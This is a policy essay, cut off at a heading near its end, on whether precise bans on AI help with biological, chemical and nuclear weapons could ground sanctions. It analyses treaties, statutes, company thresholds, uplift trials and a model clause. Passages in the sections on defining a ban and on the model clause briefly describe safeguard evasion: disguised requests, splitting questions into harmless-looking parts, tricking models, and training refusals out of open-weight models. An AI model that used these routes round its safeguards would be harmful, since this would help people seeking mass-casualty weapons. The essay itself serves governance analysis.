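# Prohibitions on Dangerous AI Uses as Grounds for Sanctions

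## What is to be banned and what counts as a sanction

Treaties outlawed biological and chemical weapons before any AI system could help someone build one. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and the heads of some AI companies have asked governments to also ban the use of AI to help make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. This would be a prohibition, a rule that forbids a specific act outright. Most AI regulation so far instead requires companies to assess and manage risks. Campaigners also speak of "red lines", limits they want nobody ever to cross, whether or not those limits are written into law.

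A sanction is a penalty imposed on a state, a company or a person in response to conduct, such as an asset freeze, a trade ban, a suspension of rights or a fine. Whether a precise prohibition on dangerous AI uses could justify sanctions on states and on the companies that build AI systems depends on which ban and which sanction, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind.

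### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in country A trains a large language model and sells access to it online. A firm in country B builds a laboratory assistant on that model and rents it to biologists. Five people in country C subscribe under false names. They have twice failed at one step in growing a dangerous pathogen using textbooks and search engines, but they complete it with the assistant's help. The police in C raid their flat before they release anything.

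The company in A is the developer because it trained the model and decided how to release it. The firm in B is the deployer. The uplift is the extra ability the five gained beyond what they could have done using other available sources.

C can prosecute the five if it has a law against what they did. B can punish the deployer, though perhaps only if the firm ignored warning signs. The developer's position is less clear. A's regulators could fine it or order it to withdraw the model, if a statute lets them. If A does nothing, other governments could freeze the company's money in their banks or stop their own firms from selling it chips. They could also claim that A itself failed in its due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from causing certain harms. The UN Security Council could act against any of these parties, unless a permanent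 member vetoed the measure.

Much of this would change if the developer had published the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model. The five could then have run their own copy, with no deployer involved and no account to close, and the developer could not have recalled the model after the arrests.

Parts of this hypothetical case have happened. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, reported five cases of users who concealed which country they were in and sought Claude's help to enhance a pathogen or toxin. It is unclear whether those were weapons projects. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) includes the word "possible" in its headline. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop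 biological weapons* omits it and describes researchers using the models to develop such weapons, a much stronger claim. The cautious wording is safer to rely on, and the difference between the two accounts suggests how hard it would be to prove a breach.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans. According to the War on the Rocks article, current tools let moderately skilled people change existing viruses, for instance to target humans or evade drugs, but the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing, and nobody can manufacture one without access to the biology supply chain. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a bioweapons project on its own. The realistic case to plan for at present is therefore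 a human group asking an AI for help.

### Four kinds of ban

A use ban forbids users and deployers to do a certain thing with an AI system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of mass surveillance, where the rule forbids anyone to deploy a system for that purpose even if the system is capable of it. In the hypothetical case, the five broke a use ban, but the developer did not, because it did not use the system.

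A ban on a behaviour concerns what the system does, whoever asks, so it binds the developer. In the essay's example, a model must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, including requests disguised to get round the safeguards. Under such a rule, the developer in A was in breach as soon as the assistant gave the help, whatever the company had intended. The two kinds of ban also call for different enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* pairs bans on uses with penalties after the fact, as with other rules on human conduct, and bans on behaviours with both penalties and pre-release design requirements.

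The OECD site essay estimates that the developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross such a line. A behaviour ban that required proof in advance could therefore put much of the industry in violation on the day it took effect, and it would be hard to justify sanctioning any one developer when so many others were also in violation.

A ban on a capability is stricter still. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses complies with a behaviour ban and violates a capability ban. The capability ban binds the developer and anyone else who distributes the model, and the evidence comes from tests, so no incident is needed. The difference between the two bans matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

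Actual proposals tend to restrict only the release of dangerous models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal with more than 300 prominent signatories, gives as one example a ban on deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, but leaves the exact definition to later talks. A US bill that Anthropic supports would let a federal judge halt the release of a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. As described, both proposals would still allow a developer to build such a model and keep it in-house.

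A ban on development closes that gap by forbidding anyone to build a class of system. The same Tom's Hardware article mentions a proposal by US Senator Bernie Sanders for a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Under such a rule, training the system is an offence even if nobody misuses it.

A state is bound by these bans if it has promised, usually by treaty, to obey them itself and to enforce them at home. A violation by one of its companies or citizens is not enough to bind it. A state can break its promise to obey by running the model in an army laboratory, and its promise to enforce by doing nothing when a private laboratory runs it.

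### Five measures called sanctions

The word "sanctions" covers at least five legal tools:

1. Security Council measures are orders that all UN members must carry out. After North Korea's nuclear test of 2006, the Council told members to stop selling it heavy weapons and to freeze assets tied to its weapons programmes.
2. One state's or bloc's own sanctions rest on its power over its own territory, banks and citizens. The United States has imposed "sweeping" sanctions of this kind on the International Criminal Court, in the words of WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).
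3. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop and repair a breach of international law. In 1978, after France blocked a Pan Am service to Paris, Washington moved to suspend Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal upheld its right to do so.
4. Export-control listings name a company on an official list, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it certain goods. The United States listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025.
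5. Regulatory fines or orders apply domestic law to a company within a regulator's reach. Authorities in the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a practice that the bloc's AI Act prohibits.

Retorsion, a milder measure than these, is an unfriendly but lawful response such as ending aid or refusing visas. It needs no prior breach, since the state was free to do it anyway.

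The list shows that governments already impose sanctions without a prohibition. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court without having to show that it had broken a weapons treaty, and it listed Zhipu on national-security grounds without alleging any prohibited use of a model. (Zhipu, now called Z.ai, appears among the organisations that signed the Global Call.) A prohibition could add a reason for the sanction that other states recognise, and a stated act that the target can avoid or stop. This would help justify the sanction and, to some extent, make it more effective.

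### The treaties already in force

Four instruments cover the weapons in question. None of them mentions AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its 189 member states ever to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. It also requires each state to prevent such work under its jurisdiction (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The convention has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), so a state that suspects a breach has to ask the Security Council to investigate.

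The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, inspects for compliance and has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the total as more than 72,000 tonnes.

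The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars the five nuclear powers it recognises from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Its other members may not acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that these other members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it can report a violation to the Security Council.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, bars all states from supporting non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such efforts. A committee of the Council reports on how states carry out the resolution but has no power to punish them. The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

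In the hypothetical case, none of the four instruments directly covers the developer, because all of them address states and a company is party to none of them. The developer faces a penalty only under some state's own law, or if a government or the Council decides to target it. States A and C would be in breach if they had never passed the laws that the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 require. If they had passed those laws and enforced them reasonably, it is not obvious that any state has breached its obligations, even though the help was real.

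The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of an inspectorate is an old problem. A group of its members met from January 1995 to July 2001 to negotiate a binding compliance protocol, but the talks ended without one (Arms Control Association, *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*). A new working group has had compliance and verification among its seven topics since 2022 (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). Its deadline is December 2026, and its second-to-last session, in August 2026, ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

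### Why proponents begin with mass-casualty weapons

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council. He proposed agreements "narrow" enough for every government to back, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), he considers such misuse serious enough for the Council to address, not only economic or technology ministries.

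The World Economic Forum piece sets three tests for a good red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability, and universality across places and times. Help with a mass-casualty weapon easily passes the last two, which helps explain why it is the favoured starting point. No government publicly claims a right to biological weapons, and 189 have renounced them by treaty.

Surveillance is a much weaker basis for sanctions, because states that want to use it themselves are poorly placed to punish others for it. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Yet governments are the main customers for surveillance tools, and even the EU bans only certain kinds of real-time biometric identification. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million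 contract with the US Department of War.

Negotiations over autonomous weapons show the same difficulty. Before the Geneva talks of November 2026, at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel signalled that they would oppose them, WGCU reported. All three already develop or use semi-autonomous weapons. The talks, which run by consensus, ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

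The United States is more open to a ban where biological weapons are concerned, though not to a new authority. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would use AI to help uphold the bioweapons ban, a pledge welcomed by NTI, a US non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats. A year later he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Britain, France and China all called for stronger rules or frameworks that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The major powers may well agree on what to ban but disagree about who should enforce it.

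Even the easy case is disputed. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the demand for such an agreement "disconnected from reality". He argues that agreement needs a shared sense of threat and a shared wish to act on it, and he sees neither China nor Russia as ready for serious talks with Washington. Biology is also dual-use. Brewing equipment can grow pathogens, so earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries. Nor does signing a ban guarantee compliance. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, near-universal membership shows only what governments will say in public, which is not enough to support a sanctions regime.

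### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for sanctions runs like this:

1. Lawmakers can write the ban precisely enough that a developer or a state knows beforehand what would break it.
2. Enough states accept the ban.
3. Investigators can pin a breach on a particular person, company or state, and prove it.
4. The law permits the chosen sanction against that target.
5. The sanction changes conduct at a tolerable cost.

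The sanction is justified if all five hold for the same ban, the same target and the same sanction. Loose versions of the argument go wrong by combining sources that apply to different targets. For example, they use the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds states, to show that a ban is accepted, and export controls, which reach companies, to show that there is legal authority for the same policy. But the Convention's 189 members accepted a ban on making and assisting with biological weapons without also accepting that a developer whose safeguards failed has done either.

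The premises also matter more for some sanctions than for others. One government can list a foreign company on its own, so the listing hardly depends on acceptance abroad, though its effect may if other suppliers step in. A fine requires a domestic statute and a regulator with jurisdiction. A countermeasure requires a breach by a state, so it depends almost entirely on responsibility and proof. Security Council measures have the broadest legal authority, but any of the five permanent members can veto them.

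Making a ban more precise can also make it harder for governments to accept. A vague ban is easy to sign, but once negotiators propose a numerical threshold, each government can work out whom it would affect. Lewis recalls that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Violations are hard to prove in this field. UNODA's *Biological weapons* explains that it is difficult to tell whether a suspicious outbreak is due to nature, accident, sabotage or attack. Governments have also made false accusations before. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which was based on satellite images and soil samples that seemed to show weapons production. An AI company's logs might be better evidence than soil, but the company under suspicion would hold them. Someone must also define a breach before anyone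 can search the logs for one. The World Economic Forum piece acknowledges that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge.

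## How precisely a ban on helping to design mass-casualty weapons can be written

No court could apply the slogan "No AI help with weapons of mass destruction" as it stands. In the hypothetical case, it leaves open whether the developer or the deployer broke the rule, whether one laboratory step counts as help, and whether it matters that neither company knew. A ban has to settle these points in advance if it is to support a sanction.

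### Seven elements

A punishable ban needs an answer on each of the following:

1. The addressee. The rule can address users, deployers, developers, states or several of them.
2. The forbidden act, such as using a system, supplying one, or failing to stop it from answering.
3. The class of weapon, which drafters can fix by kind (a biological weapon), by effect (more than 50 casualties) or by both.
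4. The degree of help. Correcting the spelling in a weapons plan is help of a sort, and nobody wants to sanction a company for it.
5. The baseline for measuring uplift, such as a library, a search engine or a rival's model.
6. The fault required, from intention through knowledge and carelessness to none at all.
7. The exceptions, for instance for vaccine research.

Most existing prohibitions avoid the difficult items by restricting what users do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Prohibitions there concern what someone does with a system nearly four times more often than what a system can do. A rule about use doesn't have to measure how much the system helped, because the offence is the user's own conduct. The drawback, Schwab and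 colleagues note, is that enforcement comes only after harm. They found definitions of general-purpose AI mostly in guidance and strategy documents, "where precision carries the least consequence".

### Defining by purpose or by list

The negotiators of the weapons treaties had a similar problem because many dangerous materials have ordinary uses. Their main solution was the general-purpose criterion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention applies much the same test to microbes and toxins.

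The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three schedules, lists of named chemicals that determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. This separation mattered in 2018, when a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Member states did not add the Novichok family to the schedules until 2019, but using the poison as a weapon was already illegal. Chlorine is still not on any schedule because industry uses so much of it, but the chlorine attacks in Syria broke the treaty.

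A purpose test has the same great advantage for AI as it has elsewhere, because it covers things nobody has thought of yet, such as a virus that a model designed last week and that no list includes. But applied to AI, the test loses most of its evidence. A tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient in someone's garage suggests a weapon because few other purposes would explain the quantity. Quantity gives no such evidence for information, since one copy of a file is as useful as a thousand, and the same file can serve a vaccine maker or a poisoner.

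It is also unclear whose purpose should count. For a chemical, it is the holder's purpose, but a chatbot's answer involves both a user, who may want to kill people, and a developer, who wants to sell a product. If developers were judged only by their own purpose, almost no commercial developer would be guilty, however careless it had been.

If a ban lists specific agents and techniques, a developer can build a filter around them, a regulator can test the filter, and both know in advance what the test covers. But while a list of chemicals only names substances, a useful list of forbidden information would have to describe the steps that make a weapon work, so it would be a manual for making one. Governments could show the details only to developers, but then nobody else would have fair notice of what the ban covers. Users can also get around a list by splitting a forbidden question into several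 that seem harmless.

The ban should probably follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in combining a definition based on purpose with a list. The definition would establish what is banned, and the list, which would be partly confidential, would determine which tests developers must run. If the list left something out, developers would miss a test, but the act would still be banned.

### Wordings already in use

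*Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains an influential short wording. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists, and says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This prohibition applies to the AI system, which has no assets that sanctions could freeze. "Actors" could be teenagers or national laboratories, who need very different help. The wording sets no baseline for measuring an increase, and "design" leaves out making and releasing the weapon. The statement also forbids AI systems to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which only states can do. However, the signatories were offering a basis for coordination, and they called for methods to make the red lines testable and for developers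 to bear the burden of showing that their systems will not cross them.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is much closer to enforceable law and is backed by fines, but it does not ban help with weapons. Its prohibitions include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predictive policing that relies solely on profiling (Randolph and Rotenberg, *The AI Red Line Challenge*, 2024). These prohibitions are fairly easy to write precisely because an inspector can check, for example, whether an employer runs emotion-recognition software.

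The Article 5 ban on manipulation is a better model for a weapons clause, because it has to deal with degree. It applies where a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. European lawmakers were willing to put "materially", "reasonably likely", "significant" and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise into a ban backed by fines. Regulators and courts can narrow such terms over time, which is harder under a treaty that has no court.

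*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifies more of the seven elements. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One listed route to such an incident is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

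SB 53 sets an unusually clear baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

This careful definition describes a risk but does not ban anything. Developers must publish how they handle the risk and report critical safety incidents, but a developer does not break the law merely because its model gave expert-level help. In the hypothetical case, the developer would probably not even have to report the event, because an incident of this type requires actual harm and the police arrived before anyone was hurt.

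New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is nearly identical to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier versions were narrower. One had a threshold of 100 deaths, according to a comparison of the two states' laws on Mondaq, a legal news site. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a New York draft under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final wording covers more, because a developer can contribute materially to a disaster that was never probable. The threshold fell from 100 to 50 to match California's, which suggests that the number is more a political choice than a finding about weapons.

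Anthropic's company policy is more specific about who receives the help. According to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the policy's CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Until May 2026, the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That month Anthropic made what it calls a clarification, and a model now reaches CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

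The change may have mattered within weeks. In June, Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the related Mythos 5 placed both models below CB-2, though with much less confidence than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older wording, that finding might have been enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version since late February. Because a company is free to revise its own policy this often, a sanction against it cannot depend on a threshold set in that policy.

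| Text | Addressee | Degree of help | Baseline | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | AI systems | "Substantially increase" the ability to design | None | An appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | No weapons clause | Manipulation clause: the decision a person would otherwise have taken | Binding ban |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Expert-level assistance" | Public sources other than foundation models | Duties to publish and report |
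| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | "Expert-level assistance" | Public sources other than foundation models | Duties to publish and report, from 2027 |
| CB-1 | Anthropic's models | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training | Not stated | Company policy |
| CB-2 | Anthropic's models | Replace world-leading specialists | The specialists | Company policy |

Lawmakers could not simply copy the company thresholds into a ban, because those thresholds describe what a model can do. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and sells both with safeguards. A law banning models with CB-1 capabilities would outlaw both, however good their safeguards.

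### Whether "substantial help" can be measured

All the wordings about weapons depend on a matter of degree, such as "substantially" or "expert-level". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to measure how much AI helps, a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have both the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the baseline in SB 53. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The companies' safety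 classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which is not a significant difference. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

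Suppose a statute defined substantial help as doubling a novice's chance of success. The interval includes 2, which would be a violation, but also 1, which means no help, and values below 1, which mean the AI lowered the chance of success. This evidence would not let a regulator prove a breach or a developer prove compliance, so whoever had the burden of proof would lose. That would be the developer under the IDAIS approach and the regulator under the usual rule that the accuser must prove the charge.

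A larger trial would narrow the interval. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a rough standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take around 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

Lawyers could dispute even good data. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). A statute that relied on such trials would have to specify which participants to count.

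A ban would also have to specify the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. AI in 2025 seems to have helped a lot with knowledge but only a little with hands-on work. So a ban on help with "design", the IDAIS term, might have covered models that a ban on help with "creation or release", the Californian phrase, would not.

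Both studies are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not fairly estimate the worst case, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences, which the participants' models often got wrong. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026. Anthropic (2026), explaining its February policy rewrite, calls this an ongoing problem, because more powerful models are on the market by the time a laboratory study ends.

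In the same document, Anthropic makes an admission that is more damaging to the case for banning capabilities. It found its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic responded to this doubt by adding safeguards, which weakens the suspicion that it finds the ambiguity convenient. The problem persists at the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the company's CB-2 judgement depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. A foreign government is unlikely to prove that a model has crossed a threshold if the developer, with full access to the model, cannot tell.

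This is a much stronger objection to banning capabilities than to banning acts. A trial estimates how much a model helps people on average, whereas a case about a breach concerns how much specific answers helped specific people. The five people in the hypothetical case had failed twice without the assistant and then succeeded with it. That is real evidence that it helped them, but it is far from conclusive, because some people in the internet group also succeeded after repeated attempts.

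### Whether advice resists definition

The World Economic Forum paper's objection, that effective advice depends on who is asking, applies even to a ban on acts. The same answer can be decisive for a specialist who needs a single figure and harmless in the hands of a beginner, who may be lost even with a hundred pages. The trials support this. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to get or use good answers. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. A developer sees only the conversation, so if the legality of an answer depends on who is reading it, the developer cannot know whether it is complying.

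A natural reply is that the law can define effective advice by reference to an imagined reader, as negligence law does with the reasonable person and CB-1 does with people who have "basic technical backgrounds". The developer's duty would then depend on how much an answer would help that reader. The actual user's intent would still matter, but only in deciding whether that user had committed an offence. Some developers already work with a definition. Anthropic runs classifiers on users' questions and its models' answers, and each classifier has to distinguish biology homework from weapons work.

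This reply shows that a definition is possible, but not that few cases would be borderline. An overly broad classifier does less harm than an overly broad ban, because a biologist whose question is wrongly blocked may lose an afternoon's work, while a company that is wrongly sanctioned can lose its suppliers. Companies also decide separately what their classifiers block, and they have reason to keep the details secret. Judging a model by its usefulness to one imaginary reader is also not enough, because a model that is useless to beginners might provide what an expert team lacks.

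### A model clause

The following example clause fills in all seven elements. It combines the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test, SB 53's casualty threshold and baseline, and two imaginary recipients based on CB-1 and CB-2.

> 1. No person or state may use an AI system to design, make or release a mass-casualty weapon.
> 2. No developer or deployer may supply an AI system that gives critical help with such a weapon if the developer or deployer knew of a serious risk of this, or would have known after reasonable tests, and failed to take reasonable precautions.
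> 3. Help is critical if it would enable a science graduate with no training in the speciality, or an expert team that lacks one specialist, to complete a necessary step that they could not complete in similar time with sources other than AI models.
> 4. A mass-casualty weapon is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Any agent qualifies, listed or not, unless its holder keeps it for peaceful or protective purposes, in a type and quantity that fit those purposes.
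> 5. A developer that publishes a model's parameters must also test for, and take precautions against, what others could make the model do by altering it at modest cost.
> 6. Paragraph 2 does not cover information that is publicly accessible in substantially the same form from sources other than AI models. Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not cover medical, protective or other peaceful work under controls that fit the risk.

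The fault standard in paragraph 2 is the most contestable choice. Requiring intent would excuse nearly every company, while requiring no fault would put a careful developer in breach the first time a clever user got round its safeguards. Carelessness is a middle standard, but "reasonable" is vague, so how well the clause works depends largely on whether a regulator specifies what counts as reasonable.

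A student asks a model how nerve agents affect the body and gets the explanation found in any pharmacology textbook. Paragraph 6 exempts the developer, and the student has no weapon in mind. The case is harder if the model combines forty publications into one ordered plan. Although each fact is public, the plan is not public "in substantially the same form", so the exemption probably doesn't apply and the outcome depends on paragraph 3. AI may help beginners most by producing such plans. Hong and colleagues found signs that the models made it easier to start a task, even when they did not help people finish it.

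A user may defeat a safeguard by tricking a model into giving critical help, as the five in the hypothetical case might have done. The user then violates paragraph 1. Whether the developer violates paragraph 2 depends on whether the trick was already known, what the developer had tested and how quickly it reacted. Industry custom would be a poor guide. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use biology despite the safeguards. Such information falls far short of critical help with a weapon, but the result suggests that the usual precautions in 2025 were not demanding. A developer can know beforehand whether it complies only if a regulator publishes a standard, such as a set of attacks that a model must withstand. Without one, the clause gives developers less notice in this case than in any other, and this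 case is also the most likely to arise.

**An open-weight model altered by a stranger.** A developer publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a stranger trains the refusals away and posts the result. The stranger is now a supplier under paragraph 2. The original developer could have foreseen this, since this kind of alteration is well known, so the developer's position under paragraph 5 depends on what the model can do without the refusals. For open-weight models, a ban on an act therefore becomes a ban on a capability, which is hard to measure. The laboratory trial, run with classifiers off, is about the closest public evidence. A developer would cite the 5.2% and 6.6% and a prosecutor would cite the upper limit of 2.62, but none of these figures would settle the matter.

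Suppose a company sells drug makers a biological design tool that proposes new proteins. Its ordinary business falls under the peaceful-work exception if it checks its customers. A customer who uses the tool to design weapons violates paragraph 1. Paragraph 3 includes the expert team because beginners cannot operate such software, so a test based only on them would always clear the company. SB 53 covers only large models designed for general use, so it would not cover the tool if the company had trained it with less than 10^26 operations or built it for a single purpose. The clause is less clear about a university that puts a similar tool online for everyone, because open access is normal in science but hard to describe as a control that fits the risk.

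**A state defence laboratory.** Government scientists use a model to predict how an enemy might alter a pathogen, so that they can prepare a vaccine. The same work would serve an offensive programme. National rules are of little use because SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The model clause does bind states, but it permits protective work, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, and the state itself will describe the purpose of its work. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits quantity. It allows a state no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals, even for permitted uses, and inspectors can check the amount. Nobody has proposed an equivalent limit for answers from a model, and it is hard to see what unit it would use.

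## Whether states already accept such a ban as binding

Almost every government has promised never to make biological or chemical weapons. The model clause goes further, since its first paragraph forbids anyone to use AI for such weapons and its second holds developers and deployers responsible for carelessness. Governments have come close to accepting the first paragraph for biological and chemical weapons, but have hardly begun to accept the second.

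### Grades of acceptance

The weakest form of acceptance is a shared moral view, where governments condemn an act without having promised anything. In a political declaration, they make a promise but deliberately keep it from being legally binding. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It also binds states that never signed anything, except, on the usual view, a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The strongest form is a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may contract out of, such as the ban on genocide or slavery. Any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

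| Grade | What it can support against a state | What it can support against a company |
|---|---|---|
| Shared moral view | Retorsion, and sanctions that rest on a government's power over its own territory, banks and citizens | Export-control listings, asset freezes and fines, if domestic law provides for them |
| Political declaration | The same, with a published promise to cite | The same |
| Treaty | Also countermeasures against a member in breach, and any penalties in the treaty itself | Also prosecution under laws that the treaty obliges its members to pass |
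| Customary law | Countermeasures against non-members too | Little beyond the treaty grade |
| Peremptory norm | Also a duty on all states to cooperate against a serious breach and not to recognise its results | Little beyond the treaty grade |

Whether states accept the ban as binding matters most for countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, because a state may take them only in response to a breach of a binding rule. The Security Council can act on any threat to the peace, whether or not the ban is binding.

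Existing weapons bans differ in legal force. Using biological or chemical weapons violates the treaties and, on the prevailing view, customary law. It is less clear that customary law also forbids helping someone else to make them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that neither treaty nor customary law comprehensively bans the use of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop the five nuclear powers it recognises from designing new ones. No treaty in force bans states in general from having radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, adopted an illustrative list of peremptory norms. The list includes no weapons ban, although its entry on the basic rules of humanitarian law might cover some uses of weapons.

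The model clause treats all four kinds of weapon alike. Its first paragraph would therefore forbid the United States and China from using AI to design a nuclear warhead, and neither has agreed to anything like that. A ban that relies on what states already accept has to be narrower. It can cover biological and chemical weapons for everyone, but nuclear weapons only for non-state actors and for states that have already renounced them.

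### What the texts forbid

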